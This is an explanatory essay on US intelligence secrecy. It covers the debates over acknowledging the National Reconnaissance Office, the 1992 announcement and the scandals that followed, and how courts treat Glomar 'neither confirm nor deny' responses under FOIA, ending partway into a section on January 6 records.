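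After 1978 the government could no longer argue that acknowledging the NRO would reveal the existence of spy satellites. The best remaining argument was that a harmless first disclosure would eventually lead to damaging ones. In the early 1970s, NRO director John McLucas had suggested to Richard Helms, then director of central intelligence, that the office be declassified. McLucas recalled in a 1996 interview that Helms was afraid of this "slippery slope". Robert Singel, the NRO's deputy director, made the same argument at the 1974 meeting.

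Singel had chaired the committee behind the National Reconnaissance Office review, which gives the most detailed account of how one disclosure might lead to another. The committee considered seven levels of disclosure, from keeping the old policy to removing the special access restrictions on everything the office did. It thought that if the government confirmed the office's name, reporters would ask who the director was, and if it named the director and his deputy, they would ask about the organization and its budget. The reviewers could think of no organization, apart from groups like the Mafia, whose name and leaders were publicly known but whose structure was not. Questions about the budget would lead to questions about contractors, and a contractor's name could reveal the technology, because anyone who learned that Eastman Kodak was involved would guess that the satellites took photographs.

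The last steps on this list could do real harm, and the reviewers were right that reporters would keep asking. But a government can answer one question and refuse the next, as the Pentagon had been doing for months when the committee wrote. The record after 1978 also counts against Helms. After Carter's speech, the government waited nine years to declassify another basic fact about satellite reconnaissance, that its photographic satellites could deliver information almost immediately, and fourteen years to declassify the NRO's name. Officials chose each release deliberately, and several times they decided to release nothing. Allen might have replied that disclosures stayed limited only because people like him kept insisting on caution.

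Some of the reviewers' other objections were mainly about domestic politics and oversight. They warned that acknowledging the office's name would alert all of Congress to activities that a few committee chairmen then kept to themselves, and would push the office toward normal budget procedures. A publicly known director might face pressure from members of Congress to buy from companies in their home states. If the organization became public, the office could expect more audits, investigations and inspections. The reviewers also listed an advantage of making the organization public, which was that Congress and the public would learn how part of the defense budget was being spent.

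The NRO valued its freedom from outside review. A July 1974 staff history, attached to the National Reconnaissance Office's *Discussion with the PFIAB* (1974), describes several attempts by other Pentagon offices to supervise the NRO. In a 1966 memo, the Defense Department's research director held back some of the NRO's money until he got answers to his questions, but he withdrew the memo after a visit from the NRO's director. The Pentagon's systems analysts tried three times between 1966 and 1969 to apply ordinary management methods to the reconnaissance program, and failed each time.

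The staff had a respectable reason for resisting outside supervision. They believed that a small organization with a short chain of command built better satellites, and the office had produced the country's most important source of intelligence. Secrecy also wasn't their only protection from supervisors, because a 1962 directive formally exempted the director from unsolicited help. But classification depends on expected damage to national security, so avoiding auditors is not a ground for it. It is impossible to separate the wish for autonomy from the fear of disclosing technology as causes of the secrecy, because the same people held both views and usually stated them together.

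In 1979 Turner was trying to simplify the special controls on intelligence that the government protects beyond the ordinary Top Secret rules. Memos show that his plan included declassifying the terms "National Reconnaissance Office" and "National Reconnaissance Program" because they "fail to meet the test of classification". That October he discussed the idea with Defense Secretary Harold Brown. A security official who followed the later exchanges complained that somebody at the NRO was "supposedly helping but in truth is just stalling and doing nothing".

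Carter left office in January 1981 before Turner's plan took effect, and the Reagan administration did not carry it out. On March 1 the *New York Times* reported that the new administration was considering declassifying the NRO. Two days later a Pentagon staff officer suggested that the newspaper was trying to provoke a government response that would help its reporters investigate further. The NRO's name stayed classified until 1992, thirteen years after the official whose job included protecting the reconnaissance program found no good reason to classify it.

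### The decision of 1992

By 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed and the NRO's secrecy was getting in the way of its work. Far more people in government, including military commanders, now used its products but could not freely mention its name. Congress was also considering two bills to reorganize the intelligence agencies, and the Senate Intelligence Committee wanted the NRO acknowledged.

In March, Robert Gates, the director of central intelligence, appointed a panel on the NRO's future, led by Robert Fuhrman, a former Lockheed executive. Its task included advising him on the issues raised by the two bills, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes released government documents. The panel's April report called the NRO's existence an "open secret" and argued that trying to keep such secrets "weakens the case for preserving 'real' secrets" (Richelson 2000). Colby's supporters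 had said much the same in 1974. The panel recommended that the government acknowledge the office, its mission, its senior officials, the locations of its headquarters and its joint management by the Defense Department and the intelligence community.

Officials spent the spring and summer deciding how to acknowledge the NRO. On May 1, the NRO's board gave guidance on how to describe the mission in unclassified terms, which officials to identify and how to handle FOIA requests. A May 28 working paper included a "Security Alternative Position", from which Richelson infers that the NRO's security staff would have preferred to keep the office covert. The State Department official who looked into possible foreign reactions recommended a low-key announcement.

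NRO director Martin Faga sent his recommendations to Gates and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney on July 30. Faga had spent twelve years on the staff of the House Intelligence Committee, which Cheney joined in the mid-1980s, and Cheney chose him for the NRO job in 1989 (Faga and Haines, 1996, *Mr Martin Faga Interviewed by Gerald Haines*). Faga told Gates and Cheney about the pressure from Congress and warned that it would be hard for the president to certify that acknowledgment would do "grave damage to the nation".

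Faga recommended acknowledging the office and its joint management, issuing a short mission statement and naming its top officials. The paper attached to his memo predicted no significant foreign reaction, because other countries had largely accepted satellite reconnaissance and the announcement would contain little new. But it also warned of "derived disclosures", facts that outsiders could work out from the ones released. To manage this slippery slope without keeping the office secret, it called for a law exempting the NRO's operational files from FOIA searches.

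Faga presented his case to Cheney and Gates in person on September 2. The public version of his notes omits what the other officials thought, so it is unclear who argued against him or how hard. The next day, Gates formally recommended declassification to Cheney. On September 15, Gates sent another letter specifying which facts to release, and the acting secretary of defense declared them unclassified on September 17. Deputy Secretary Donald Atwood announced the decision on September 18, 1992.

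Money may have influenced the timing. The Los Angeles Times' *Secret Spy-in-the-Sky Agency Disclosed*, published the day after the announcement, reported that the NRO's annual budget had risen above $5 billion and that Congress had just cut it for the first time. In 1974 secrecy had protected the NRO from awkward questions about spending, but the newspaper reported that intelligence officials now feared further cuts if nobody could mention the office in an open hearing.

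### What the announcement released and withheld

The Department of Defense announced the NRO's existence in a one-page *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992). The first sentence credits the decision to Atwood, on Gates's recommendation, and the second begins, "There is a National Reconnaissance Office". The second sentence also identifies the NRO as a Defense Department agency and names the National Reconnaissance Program, which funds it and whose existence had been Top Secret in 1963. The memorandum discloses that the program covers some aircraft as well as satellites.

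The next paragraph describes the NRO's mission, which is to ensure the country has the technology and equipment to collect intelligence worldwide from space and the air. The intelligence helps the government monitor arms control agreements, get warning of threats and plan military operations. This is much more informative than the 1957 manual's description of the NSA, since a reader could tell what the NRO built and why. But the paragraph refers only to "data collection systems", which covers both cameras and antennas without revealing the antennas. It also names no target country or satellite.

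The announcement's longest paragraph sets out the chain of command. The secretary of defense has ultimate responsibility for the NRO, and its director reports to him. The director of central intelligence decides what the satellites should look at and how often, and he and the secretary approve the budget together. The NRO's director carries out the work through the Defense Department and the CIA. The reviewers in 1974 had worried that the CIA's involvement would cause alarm. This paragraph is the most useful part of the announcement for accountability because it showed members of Congress and reporters which officials to question about which decisions, although it gave them no law or directive against which to judge the answers.

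The announcement then names three people: Faga, his deputy Jimmie Hill, and Rear Admiral Daniel March, the deputy director for military support. Faga told the NRO's other employees the same day that their connection to the office was still secret and that they should admit only to working for their parent organizations, such as the Air Force or the Navy. Earlier guidance had advised them which entrances to use to avoid reporters.

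The announcement gives a Pentagon address and a telephone number. The Fuhrman panel had wanted to disclose the headquarters locations, but it does not mention the Air Force base in El Segundo, California, where, according to the Los Angeles Times, many of the NRO's employees worked. According to the announcement's final sentence, everything else about the office remained classified, including the size of its staff and budget, its internal structure, its contractors and its launches. The announcement does not give the year the office began, and the newspaper dated it to 1960, a year too early.

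John Pike, a space analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, called the announcement a milestone but added, "it's not like they've told us anything we didn't know". Specialists like Pike already knew what it disclosed, but they could now cite an official statement. The announcement was more informative for readers who had missed two decades of scattered press reports.

Gates and Cheney accepted most of Faga's recommendations but rejected two, which Richelson says mainly concerned signals intelligence. The announcement also left out the NRO's organization and the names of its directorate chiefs, which officials had considered releasing. These decisions were probably connected. The NRO had recently reorganized into directorates for different kinds of collection, including one for signals intelligence, so publishing its structure would have revealed that it had satellites for intercepting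 signals.

The public documents do not explain why Gates and Cheney rejected the proposals on signals intelligence. Allen's old argument about targets changing how they communicate is one possible reason. Another comes from a partly censored 1995 State Department memo, written when the NRO proposed the disclosure again. Richelson reads it as showing concern about Australia, Britain and Germany, which hosted ground stations for the satellites and might face questions at home if the United States admitted what the stations were for. President Bill Clinton's administration acknowledged signals intelligence satellites in September 1996, eighteen years after Carter acknowledged the photographic ones.

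## What changed after the National Reconnaissance Office was acknowledged?

Supporters of the 1992 announcement hoped it would make the NRO easier to work with and its remaining secrets easier to defend. Opponents had feared audits, awkward questions and a slide toward damaging disclosures. The audits came first. Within four years the NRO went through two public scandals, neither of which concerned what its satellites were watching. The first was about an office building. The second was about unspent money, and the NRO's director and deputy director lost their jobs over it.

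### A secret headquarters in Virginia

In the 1980s the NRO consisted of three largely separate programs, run by the Air Force in Los Angeles and by the CIA and the Navy around Washington. Its directors wanted to bring them together, and in the early 1990s the Senate Intelligence Committee pressed them to do so. But a secret agency could not buy land in its own name. According to *Westfields* (Moreno, 2015), a history published by the NRO, a subsidiary of the contractor Rockwell agreed in November 1990 to buy a 68-acre site in Chantilly, Virginia, on the NRO's behalf. Roger Marsh, who managed the project, said his team needed a cover story because the NRO did not officially exist.

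The cover story continued after the 1992 announcement, and the NRO's building stayed classified for almost two more years while contractors put up four office towers with about a million square feet of space. Senate committee staff examined the project while auditing all the intelligence agencies' facilities, and briefed senators on it in July 1994. Some people wanted to keep the building classified for another 18 months and discuss it only in closed session. President Clinton declassified it instead, and four senators held a press conference on August 8. John Warner of Virginia, the committee's vice chairman, suggested that the NRO might have "created a Taj Mahal".

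Two days later the committee held what Moreno calls the first public hearing in the NRO's history. The transcript, published as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *NRO Headquarters Project* (1995), shows how senators had pieced together the cost. In November 1992 the NRO had told committee staff that the building would cost $175 a square foot, or $186 million. In May or June 1994 it gave the auditors a budget of $347 million. By August officials expected to spend $310 million. These figures overstate the increase because the first estimate left out furniture, while the later totals included furniture and computers.

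Dennis DeConcini of Arizona, the committee's chairman, said his committee had received "minimal" notification. He said that Martin Faga, the NRO's director until 1993, had never mentioned the building when he testified. But Faga had written 22 letters to the congressional committees about the project, and Warner denied at the hearing that Congress had known nothing. The senators had supported the merger and approved the purchase of the land.

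They did not have a total price. The NRO had put the money in the "base" of its budget, which is meant for continuing costs, and had never presented the building as a separate project. Senator Howard Metzenbaum of Ohio said that the NRO had not budgeted separately for the building even internally, so its officials struggled to produce a total when the auditors asked for one. Warner added that Congress required its prior approval for land and building purchases, and that the NRO had never specifically sought approval for this one.

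The House Intelligence Committee took the NRO's side the next day. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Larry Combest of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, called the charges of deception "absolutely erroneous" and said that some people needed to do their homework. Marsh testified that Congress had authorized the NRO to hire builders directly, and that he thought he had followed Congress's wishes throughout.

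A joint Defense Department and CIA team reported in November 1994 that it had found "no intent to mislead Congress", as Richelson quotes it. The team thought the cost per square foot was reasonable, but it also found that the NRO had ignored budgeting guidelines that would have flagged the building as a new initiative, and that no independent reviewer had checked how much space the NRO needed. The towers had room for another 500 to 1,000 people. The Defense Department and the CIA ran the NRO together, so they had some interest in clearing it, but the House committee's Democratic chairman had also concluded that the NRO had not hidden the project from Congress.

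The team also thought that if the government had built openly, an independent review might have led to a smaller building. If officials had declassified the project earlier, they might have put the NRO on a military base instead. Rockwell had also paid real estate taxes that the government might have avoided. The team admitted that it was guessing, but these findings are the clearest evidence that the NRO's secrecy wasted money.

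### Billions of dollars in unspent money

In September 1995 the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Agency Reportedly Salted Away $1-Billion Fund* reported that the NRO had accumulated more than $1 billion in unspent funds without telling its supervisors at the Pentagon and the CIA or its overseers in Congress. Members of both chambers had complained about the NRO's finances in June.

Estimates rose as investigators went through the accounts, mostly because their counts became more complete. An early survey found $1.7 billion, and by January 1996 the *New York Times* was reporting more than $2 billion. The NRO's official history, *Management of the National Reconnaissance Program*, says a further review raised the total to $3.7 billion. Aviation Week's *NRO Lost Track Of $4 Billion* reported that the total had approached $4 billion.

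Satellites take years to build and often run late, so NRO managers kept some of one year's money to cover the next year's bills. The Senate committee accepted that some of this was prudent. But canceled programs and overestimated costs increased the surplus. Each program office had its own accounting system, left over from the years when the offices were secret even from one another. Nobody added up the balances, so even the NRO's leaders did not know the total.

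The practice was legal, and Senator Robert Kerrey of Nebraska, by then the committee's vice chairman, said that no money had been lost or misspent. The committee objected that the government could not use the money for anything else while it sat in the NRO's accounts. Congress moved $820 million of the NRO's budget to peacekeeping in Bosnia, on top of the $1.2 billion it had already taken back.

In February 1996, Defense Secretary William Perry and John Deutch, the director of central intelligence, removed the NRO's director, Jeffrey Harris, and his deputy, Jimmie Hill. They said in a statement printed in The Spokesman-Review that the NRO's management practices "must be improved". The new director, Keith Hall, introduced a single financial system. The NRO's history claims that other federal departments were copying its methods by 1999. That is the agency's own account, but the chairman of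 the House Intelligence Committee also thought Hall had done a good job.

### What did acknowledgment add?

People with security clearances found the problems with both the building and the money. The two intelligence committees had overseen the NRO since the 1970s and could cut its budget without telling the public that it existed. Congress therefore did not need the 1992 announcement to learn about either problem.

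The announcement made more difference to what happened afterwards. Metzenbaum recalled that while the NRO was secret, committee members could not say its name or even its initials in public. In 1994 they questioned officials about it under oath in front of reporters. James Woolsey, then director of central intelligence, had to admit that he had learned the cost of the headquarters only very recently. The dismissals were also public, whereas before 1992 the government could not have announced that it was firing the NRO's director for mismanagement.

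Acknowledgment also let the public judge the overseers, which was probably its most valuable effect. DeConcini conceded at the hearing that his committee "came up short" and should have asked more questions. In 1996 the *New York Times* criticized the same committee for boasting about reining in the NRO while saying little about its own earlier failure to notice the mismanagement. Voters cannot tell whether a committee is properly supervising an agency they have never heard of, and cleared committees have little reason to advertise their own failures.

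Openness also caused problems. Newspapers reported that the NRO had kept Congress uninformed, which was at best half true, and Combest predicted that the public would remember the "flamboyant headlines" and forget the rebuttals. Warner regretted that the story had come out before his committee heard the executive branch's side.

Officials also kept withholding basic figures. At an open hearing transcribed in the U.S. Congress' *1996 Congressional Hearings* (1996), Senator Arlen Specter, the new committee chairman, asked Deutch why Americans should not know how much excess money the NRO had held. Deutch replied that a single figure would mislead people who did not know the size of the program. This was a weak argument, since the government itself was keeping that size secret.

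Acknowledgment also let people outside government address FOIA requests to the NRO. In April 2018 John Greenewald, who runs The Black Vault, requested a Top Secret briefing on the agency's legal status that its lawyers had given to inspectors in 1995. Greenewald (2018) reports in *Legal Status of NRO* that he received it the next month. By then the briefing was more than twenty years old, and its release came too late for voters in 1995 to use it.

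### The end of the Cold War

Much of the new scrutiny would probably have come anyway. The plan to merge the three programs dated from the 1980s. Defense budgets were falling, and senators wanted to know why a Cold War agency needed such a large headquarters. The audit that examined the building covered every intelligence agency. The Senate committee was also becoming more open. DeConcini said it had held more open hearings in the previous 18 months than in the 16 years before that.

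The unspent money might also have been discovered without the announcement. When the NRO reorganized in 1992, it merged its programs before it merged their accounts, and someone would eventually have had to reconcile those accounts. Congress could have taken the money back through the classified budget.

The open hearing and the public dismissals are much harder to explain without the acknowledgment. Deutch and Woolsey also told the Senate committee that the NRO's new public status should change how it paid for buildings. Deutch, then deputy defense secretary, said that a publicly acknowledged agency's headquarters should normally go through ordinary government construction procedures. But the announcement was partly a result of the Cold War's end, so a single case cannot fully separate the two causes. Acknowledging the agency was also not enough to make its headquarters public, and Clinton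 had to declassify the building separately.

### New legal protections

Officials tried to replace some of the protection that the NRO lost in 1992. Faga had told employees to keep their connection to the office secret at first. The Defense Department also drafted a National Reconnaissance Office Security Act, and its general counsel, David Addington, prepared a letter to the Speaker of the House explaining it. According to Richelson, the bill would have exempted the NRO from FOIA and other legal requirements to provide information about its organization, functions and intelligence collection files. It would have given the NRO much the same protection that section 6 of the 1959 Act gave the NSA.

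Nobody introduced the bill, but the NRO got some of this protection in other ways. By 1996 it had its own disclosure statute, and a U.S. House of Representatives report that year described a bill to remove "unnecessary differences" between that statute and the Defense Intelligence Agency's. The NRO later received an exemption from searching its "operational files" in response to FOIA requests, as Faga's 1992 paper had recommended.

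An exemption from searching is stronger than an ordinary FOIA exemption, which still requires an agency to look for the requested records, review them and justify anything it withholds. An agency does not have to search exempt operational files. Requesters can still ask for other records, such as Greenewald's legal briefing, but they largely cannot get the files that would show how the NRO collects intelligence.

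### Did the slippery slope appear?

Many disclosures followed the 1992 announcement, as Richard Helms had predicted two decades earlier. *Lifting the Veil on NRO Satellite Systems and Ground Stations* (Richelson, 2012) traces most of them.

| Date | What the government disclosed |
|---|---|
| February 1995 | Photographs from CORONA and two other early satellite programs, ARGON and LANYARD |
| September 1996 | The fact that American satellites intercept signals |
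| December 1996 | Which new launches carry NRO satellites |
| 1998 | GRAB, an early satellite that intercepted Soviet radar signals |
| September 2002 | Photographs from the KH-7 camera and mapping pictures from the KH-9 |
| 2005 | POPPY, the successor to GRAB |
| 2008 | Five ground stations, including one in Australia and one in Britain |
| September 2011 | Details of the GAMBIT and HEXAGON photographic satellites |
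| July 2012 | Details of QUILL, a radar satellite that flew once, in 1964 |

According to Richelson's 2012 account, the decision to declassify signals satellites came about a year before the public announcement in September 1996. By 2008 the NRO had also published its organizational structure on its website, information that officials had withheld in 1992.

Helms was right that one disclosure can make the next one easier. In August 1997 the NSA's director, Kenneth Minihan, proposed declassifying POPPY. He argued that the government had already acknowledged intercepting signals from space, so it was time to make some of the older systems public. FOIA requests also put pressure on officials to disclose programs. When someone asked for records on QUILL in 1999, the NRO refused to confirm or deny that the satellite had existed. When a second request came in 2009, the records were still classified,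 but the NRO had learned that it could not legally keep them that way. It declassified the program in 2012.

But officials could still delay or block declassification. They took eight years to declassify POPPY. In 1997 Hall proposed releasing the photographs and technical details from GAMBIT and HEXAGON. Other officials objected because the best pictures were sharper than those from commercial satellites, and some did not want to release any pictures of Israel. In 2002 the government released only part of the material, without the pictures of Israel, and it did not release technical details on a large scale until 2011.

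The satellite programs in the table had ended at least two decades before their release. The disclosures about current operations mostly confirmed what outsiders had already worked out. Amateur observers could often track a new satellite's orbit, and the launch site was another clue. The NRO told its managers that acknowledging launches was "a calculated risk management decision". Its deputy director told employees that such disclosures would make the security system more credible, much as the Fuhrman panel had argued in 1992.

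### Evidence of harm

In November 2000, a commission that Congress had set up to review the NRO said that widespread knowledge of the agency's existence and public speculation about how it used its satellites had helped terrorists and other adversaries learn to hide from the satellites. Kerrey, who led the commission with Representative Porter Goss, said, "We've got to get back to black". In 1994 he had told the Senate hearing that declassifying the headquarters made the country safer. The two positions are compatible, because keeping an office building secret does not protect satellites.

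The commission's claim combines knowledge that the NRO exists with knowledge of its programs and activities, which is more useful to an adversary. Someone hiding a missile wants to know when a satellite will pass overhead and what it can see. He learns neither from the name of the office that built it, and President Carter had acknowledged the photographic satellites in 1978. The commission had a better case against disclosing particular programs and activities, but the NRO's history contains no example of an adversary who benefited from either kind of disclosure.

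The commission also proposed a secret new office, exempt from many procurement rules, to develop advanced satellites and restore some of the NRO's old independence. Hall, too, worried that the NRO had become too cautious to innovate. These concerns give some support to the officials who argued in the 1970s that outside supervision would make the NRO worse at its job. But Hall blamed a focus on streamlined budgets, and the commission mainly blamed too little money and too little attention from presidents and other senior officials, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from acknowledgment.

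Richelson's accounts of the declassifications do not report any damage from the 1992 announcement. This is only modest evidence that the announcement did no harm, because the government would probably classify proof that an adversary had exploited a disclosure. In 1995 the NRO commissioned a study of how well it had concealed its launches, but censors removed the discussion of adversaries' reactions from the released draft.

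## What is a Glomar response, and when do courts reject it?

In March 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific, northwest of Hawaii. The Soviet navy searched for months without finding it, but American intelligence located the wreck about 16,500 feet down. To raise it secretly, the CIA paid for a recovery ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, and the billionaire Howard Hughes lent his name to a cover story about mining the ocean floor. The ship began the salvage in June 1974 and brought up part of the submarine.

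The cover story failed after burglars broke into Hughes's office and took papers describing his agreement with the CIA. OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the federal office that mediates FOIA disputes, dates the first news story to February 1975. On March 19 the *New York Times* ran Seymour Hersh's account on its front page. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a private group that collects declassified documents, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told President Gerald Ford that day that he wanted to confirm the story. Schlesinger called the salvage "a major American accomplishment", but the government did not take his advice.

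Harriet Phillippi, a Washington correspondent for *Rolling Stone*, then sent the CIA a FOIA request for records of its attempts to persuade news organizations not to publish the story. People often misremember the request as being about the ship itself. The CIA turned her down, and she sued. In the D.C. Circuit's first opinion in the case, *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency*, Wright (1976) recounts the agency's argument that it could withhold not only any records but also "any data that might reveal the existence of any such records".

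The wording is older than the Glomar case. David Langbart, in *“Neither Confirm Nor Deny” Before the Glomar Explorer*, cites an order of June 1878 in which Secretary of State William Evarts told his staff to give "neither affirmative or negative replies" to outsiders' questions about the department's work. In 1911 a New England railroad told the *Boston Globe* that it would "neither confirm nor deny" reports about its plans. The railroad did not owe the newspaper an answer, but the CIA had to persuade a court because it was using the phrase against a law that gives people a right to government records.

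### Why the answer has to be the same either way

Suppose a foreign intelligence service suspects that one of its twelve officers in Vienna is secretly working for the CIA. It gets an American to file twelve FOIA requests, one for each officer's name. If the CIA replies "we have no records" to eleven of them and "we refuse to answer" to the twelfth, the refusal alone identifies its source. To protect him, the CIA has to give the same answer to all twelve requests, including the eleven about officers who don't work for it.

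A Glomar response is therefore not evidence that records exist. If an agency refused to confirm or deny having records about a classified AGI program, the requester could not infer that the program existed. For the same reason, agencies will often refuse to answer when the truth is a harmless "no".

The argument works only when outsiders are unsure whether an agency has files on a subject. If everyone knows it must, giving the same answer every time protects nothing. Most of the litigation since 1976 has been about whose statements count as proof that the uncertainty is gone.

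Glomar responses also save agencies a lot of work. Normally an agency searches for the records and decides what to release. If the requester sues, it usually produces a list called a Vaughn index, which describes each document it is withholding and explains why. An agency that gives a Glomar response ordinarily does not search. An agency can also split a request, searching its acknowledged files while refusing to say whether its classified files contain any relevant records.

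### What an agency has to prove

The court in *Phillippi* accepted that an agency could sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that it had records. But it required the agency to justify the refusal publicly, in as much detail as it could. Otherwise Phillippi would have had to argue against reasons that only the judge and the CIA had seen.

The agency also has to tie its refusal to one of FOIA's nine exemptions. Intelligence agencies rely mainly on Exemption 1, for classified information, and Exemption 3, for information protected by secrecy statutes such as the NSA's section 6. The CIA usually cites the National Security Act of 1947, which protects "intelligence sources and methods". In *Connell v. CIA*, a 2024 case about Guantánamo Bay, the D.C. Circuit found that Exemption 3 was enough, so it did not consider whether the CIA had classified the information properly.

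Other agencies more often cite privacy. If someone asks the FBI for its file on a neighbor, releasing even a heavily censored file would reveal that the FBI had investigated him. The FBI can refuse to say whether a file exists, unless the neighbor has consented or died, or the public interest in how the agency does its work outweighs his privacy. The reasoning is the same as for the officer in Vienna, but the harm here is to one person's reputation.

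Agencies have also stretched the response to cover less obvious subjects. In January 2023 the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group that opposes what it considers unlawful administrative power, asked the FBI for records of payments to social media companies. The FBI would neither confirm nor deny that it had any, citing an exemption for law enforcement techniques. The group's *NCLA Urges D.C. Court to End FBI’s Stonewalling over Payments* (2026) argues that the FBI has publicly acknowledged for years that it reimburses Twitter and other companies for the cost of answering legal demands. This is the plaintiff's account, and the case was still undecided when the group asked for judgment in June 2026. If the account is accurate, the FBI will struggle to explain how confirming that it has any records would help criminals.

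Judges give "substantial weight" to what intelligence officials say about sources and methods, and uphold a Glomar response if the explanation is logical or plausible. In *Connell*, the CIA's fairly general declaration warned that an answer could reveal the agency's priorities, resources, capabilities and relationships with other agencies. The court thought the CIA could arguably have given more detail but upheld the refusal, which is hard to reconcile with the 1976 demand for as much public explanation as possible. However, Connell had not argued that the declaration was too vague, and a requester who does might have more success.

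### The *Fitzgibbon* test

A requester can also argue that the information is already public. Courts usually apply the three-part test for official acknowledgment from the D.C. Circuit's *Fitzgibbon v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1990), which requires the earlier disclosure to be specific enough, to match the information requested, and to be official and documented.

In a Glomar case, the information at issue is whether records exist, so the earlier disclosure must settle that question, but it does not have to reveal what the records contain. A general statement that the CIA works on a subject is usually not enough, because it does not establish that the agency has the particular records requested.

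The CIA has no parent department, so only the agency itself, the president or someone the president has authorized can acknowledge its records. The strictest application of this rule is *Frugone v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1999). Eduardo Frugone wanted his personnel records, and the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, had told him the CIA kept them. The D.C. Circuit still let the CIA refuse to confirm that it had ever employed him.

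Judges give two main reasons for disregarding statements from outside the agency. The first is that only the agency's own confirmation removes all doubt. This is convincing for press reports but less so for the letter in Frugone's case, since the federal personnel office that wrote it should know where a federal personnel file is.

The second reason is that outsiders should not have the authority to waive an agency's secrecy. If the personnel office could waive secrecy for the CIA, a clerk with no responsibility for intelligence could expose a covert employee by mistake. Congress could likewise force out a secret by publishing it over the CIA's objections. This is the better reason for the rule, and it explains why judges do not ask how credible the outside speaker is. But judges could deny outsiders the power to waive secrecy and still consider their statements when assessing whether the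 agency's explanation is plausible. The federal appeals courts disagree about whether judges should do so.

### Drone strikes and a president's tweet

The CIA lost an important Glomar case in March 2013. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had asked for the CIA's records on the use of drones to kill people. The CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had any, arguing that an answer would reveal whether it was involved in drone strikes or even interested in them.

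But President Barack Obama, his counterterrorism adviser and the CIA's own director had all spoken publicly about American drone strikes. In *ACLU v. CIA* the D.C. Circuit held that, after these statements, it "strains credulity" to suggest that an agency responsible for national security intelligence might have no interest in the subject. The National Security Archive quotes the court's conclusion that the CIA's position was "neither logical nor plausible".

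The D.C. Circuit later explained why the ACLU had won. *Fitzgibbon* requires official statements to match the secret exactly, but statements that don't can still defeat a Glomar response if they directly undermine the agency's reason for giving it. The CIA had claimed to be protecting the secret of whether it had any interest in drone strikes, but statements by Obama and his officials had made that interest public. A narrower claim about whether the CIA carried out the strikes might have survived, because confirming its interest in them did not reveal that.

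President Trump's 2017 tweet about ending "payments to Syrian rebels" was too ambiguous to establish that the CIA had any records of such payments, even though Trump had as much authority to acknowledge a CIA program as Obama did. Obama and his officials, by contrast, had left no doubt that the United States was carrying out drone strikes.

The ACLU gained little from its victory in practice. After years of litigation, it had established that the drone records existed but had learned nothing about their contents. When a Glomar response fails, the agency has to search for records and justify withholding them in the ordinary way, and it can still withhold everything. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit allowed the government to keep all of the drone records secret, as the ACLU acknowledges in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024) in a later case.

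An agency that has to admit it has matching records can still refuse to say how many there are or what they are, which is called a "no number, no list" response. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, one of the three judges in *Connell*, wrote separately that this response is justified only in unusual circumstances and needs a particularly persuasive affidavit, whereas a Glomar response has to meet only the ordinary standard. So an agency may find it harder to justify a "no number, no list" response than a Glomar response, even though the first reveals more.

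The CIA still uses the "no number, no list" response. The Department of Justice's *James Madison Project v. CIA* (2025), a summary of a district court ruling, describes a request for the intelligence behind a January 2022 CIA assessment of anomalous health incidents, the unexplained illnesses often called Havana syndrome. The CIA could hardly deny that its assessment had relied on some intelligence, so it admitted to having records but would not give their number, dates, authors or subjects.

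### *Connell* and the evidence judges may consider

In 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published the summary of its report on the CIA's detention program, after its staff reviewed more than six million pages of records. According to the summary, fourteen prisoners whom the CIA moved to Guantánamo Bay in September 2006 "remained under the operational control of the CIA". In 2017 James Connell, a lawyer for one of them, asked the CIA for records showing what this control involved during their first five months there.

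The CIA searched only a database of records it had already released or reviewed for possible release. It found three documents, released two with deletions and withheld the third. It would neither confirm nor deny that it had other documents showing a classified connection to the subject.

Connell first argued that the CIA had already acknowledged its control of the prisoners. The CIA had commented on a draft of the Senate report and taken part in the review that declassified the summary. On August 6, 2024, the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument because the committee had chosen the words "operational control", and the CIA's involvement did not make them the CIA's own statement. The two documents the CIA had released did not help Connell either. One, an agreement between the CIA and the Defense Department, stated that the prisoners were under the "exclusive responsibility and control" of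 the secretary of defense.

Connell also argued that even if outside evidence could not waive the CIA's secrecy, it could show that the CIA's explanation was implausible. He pointed to the Senate report, documents from the Director of National Intelligence, and testimony from the commander of the camp where the prisoners were held. The court called this an "end-run" around its earlier cases. Under Connell's reasoning, Frugone could have used the personnel office's letter to defeat the CIA.

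The Second Circuit had taken the opposite view in *Florez v. CIA* (2016). The son of a former Cuban diplomat requested the CIA's records on his father and got a Glomar response. While his appeal was pending, the FBI released several documents about the diplomat. The Second Circuit agreed that the FBI could not waive the CIA's secrecy, but it told the lower court to consider the documents anyway, since judges should not have to "bury [their] head in the sand". Judge Debra Livingston dissented, arguing that this would let one agency's disclosures force another to reveal classified information.

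When the case returned to the lower court, the CIA withdrew its Glomar response, searched its files and released some records whose existence it had refused to confirm. The original refusal may still have been justified, because the FBI's disclosures came after it and may have changed how much harm an answer would do. But the case suggests that judges can consider outside evidence without forcing an agency to give up its most sensitive secrets, since the agency can still argue for withholding each document.

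The ACLU asked the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement and claimed that in Connell's case "everyone can see for themselves" that more records exist. That claim overstates the evidence. The agreement with the Defense Department was evidence against CIA control, and the D.C. Circuit doubted that Connell's other material would have been enough even if it had come from the CIA. Still, the CIA had delivered fourteen prisoners to the camp, signed an agreement about them and prepared a briefing on them for its director's visit. It very probably has other papers that bear on who controlled the camp.

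The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 30, 2025, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA*. That left the two circuits in disagreement, so the evidence a judge will consider depends partly on where the requester sues. The D.C. Circuit's rule matters more in practice because, by the ACLU's count, more than half of the federal decisions that mention "Glomar" come from courts in that circuit.

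### The January 6 records

The conservative group Judicial Watch has sued the CIA for records about the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, including records on the shots fired inside the building and on requests for the CIA's help. Another agency, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), gave Judicial Watch text messages that provide some evidence of a CIA role. The Washington Examiner's *CIA played key Jan. 6 roles, texts reveal* quotes one that mentions "two CIA bomb techs". Another refers to CIA dog teams on standby.

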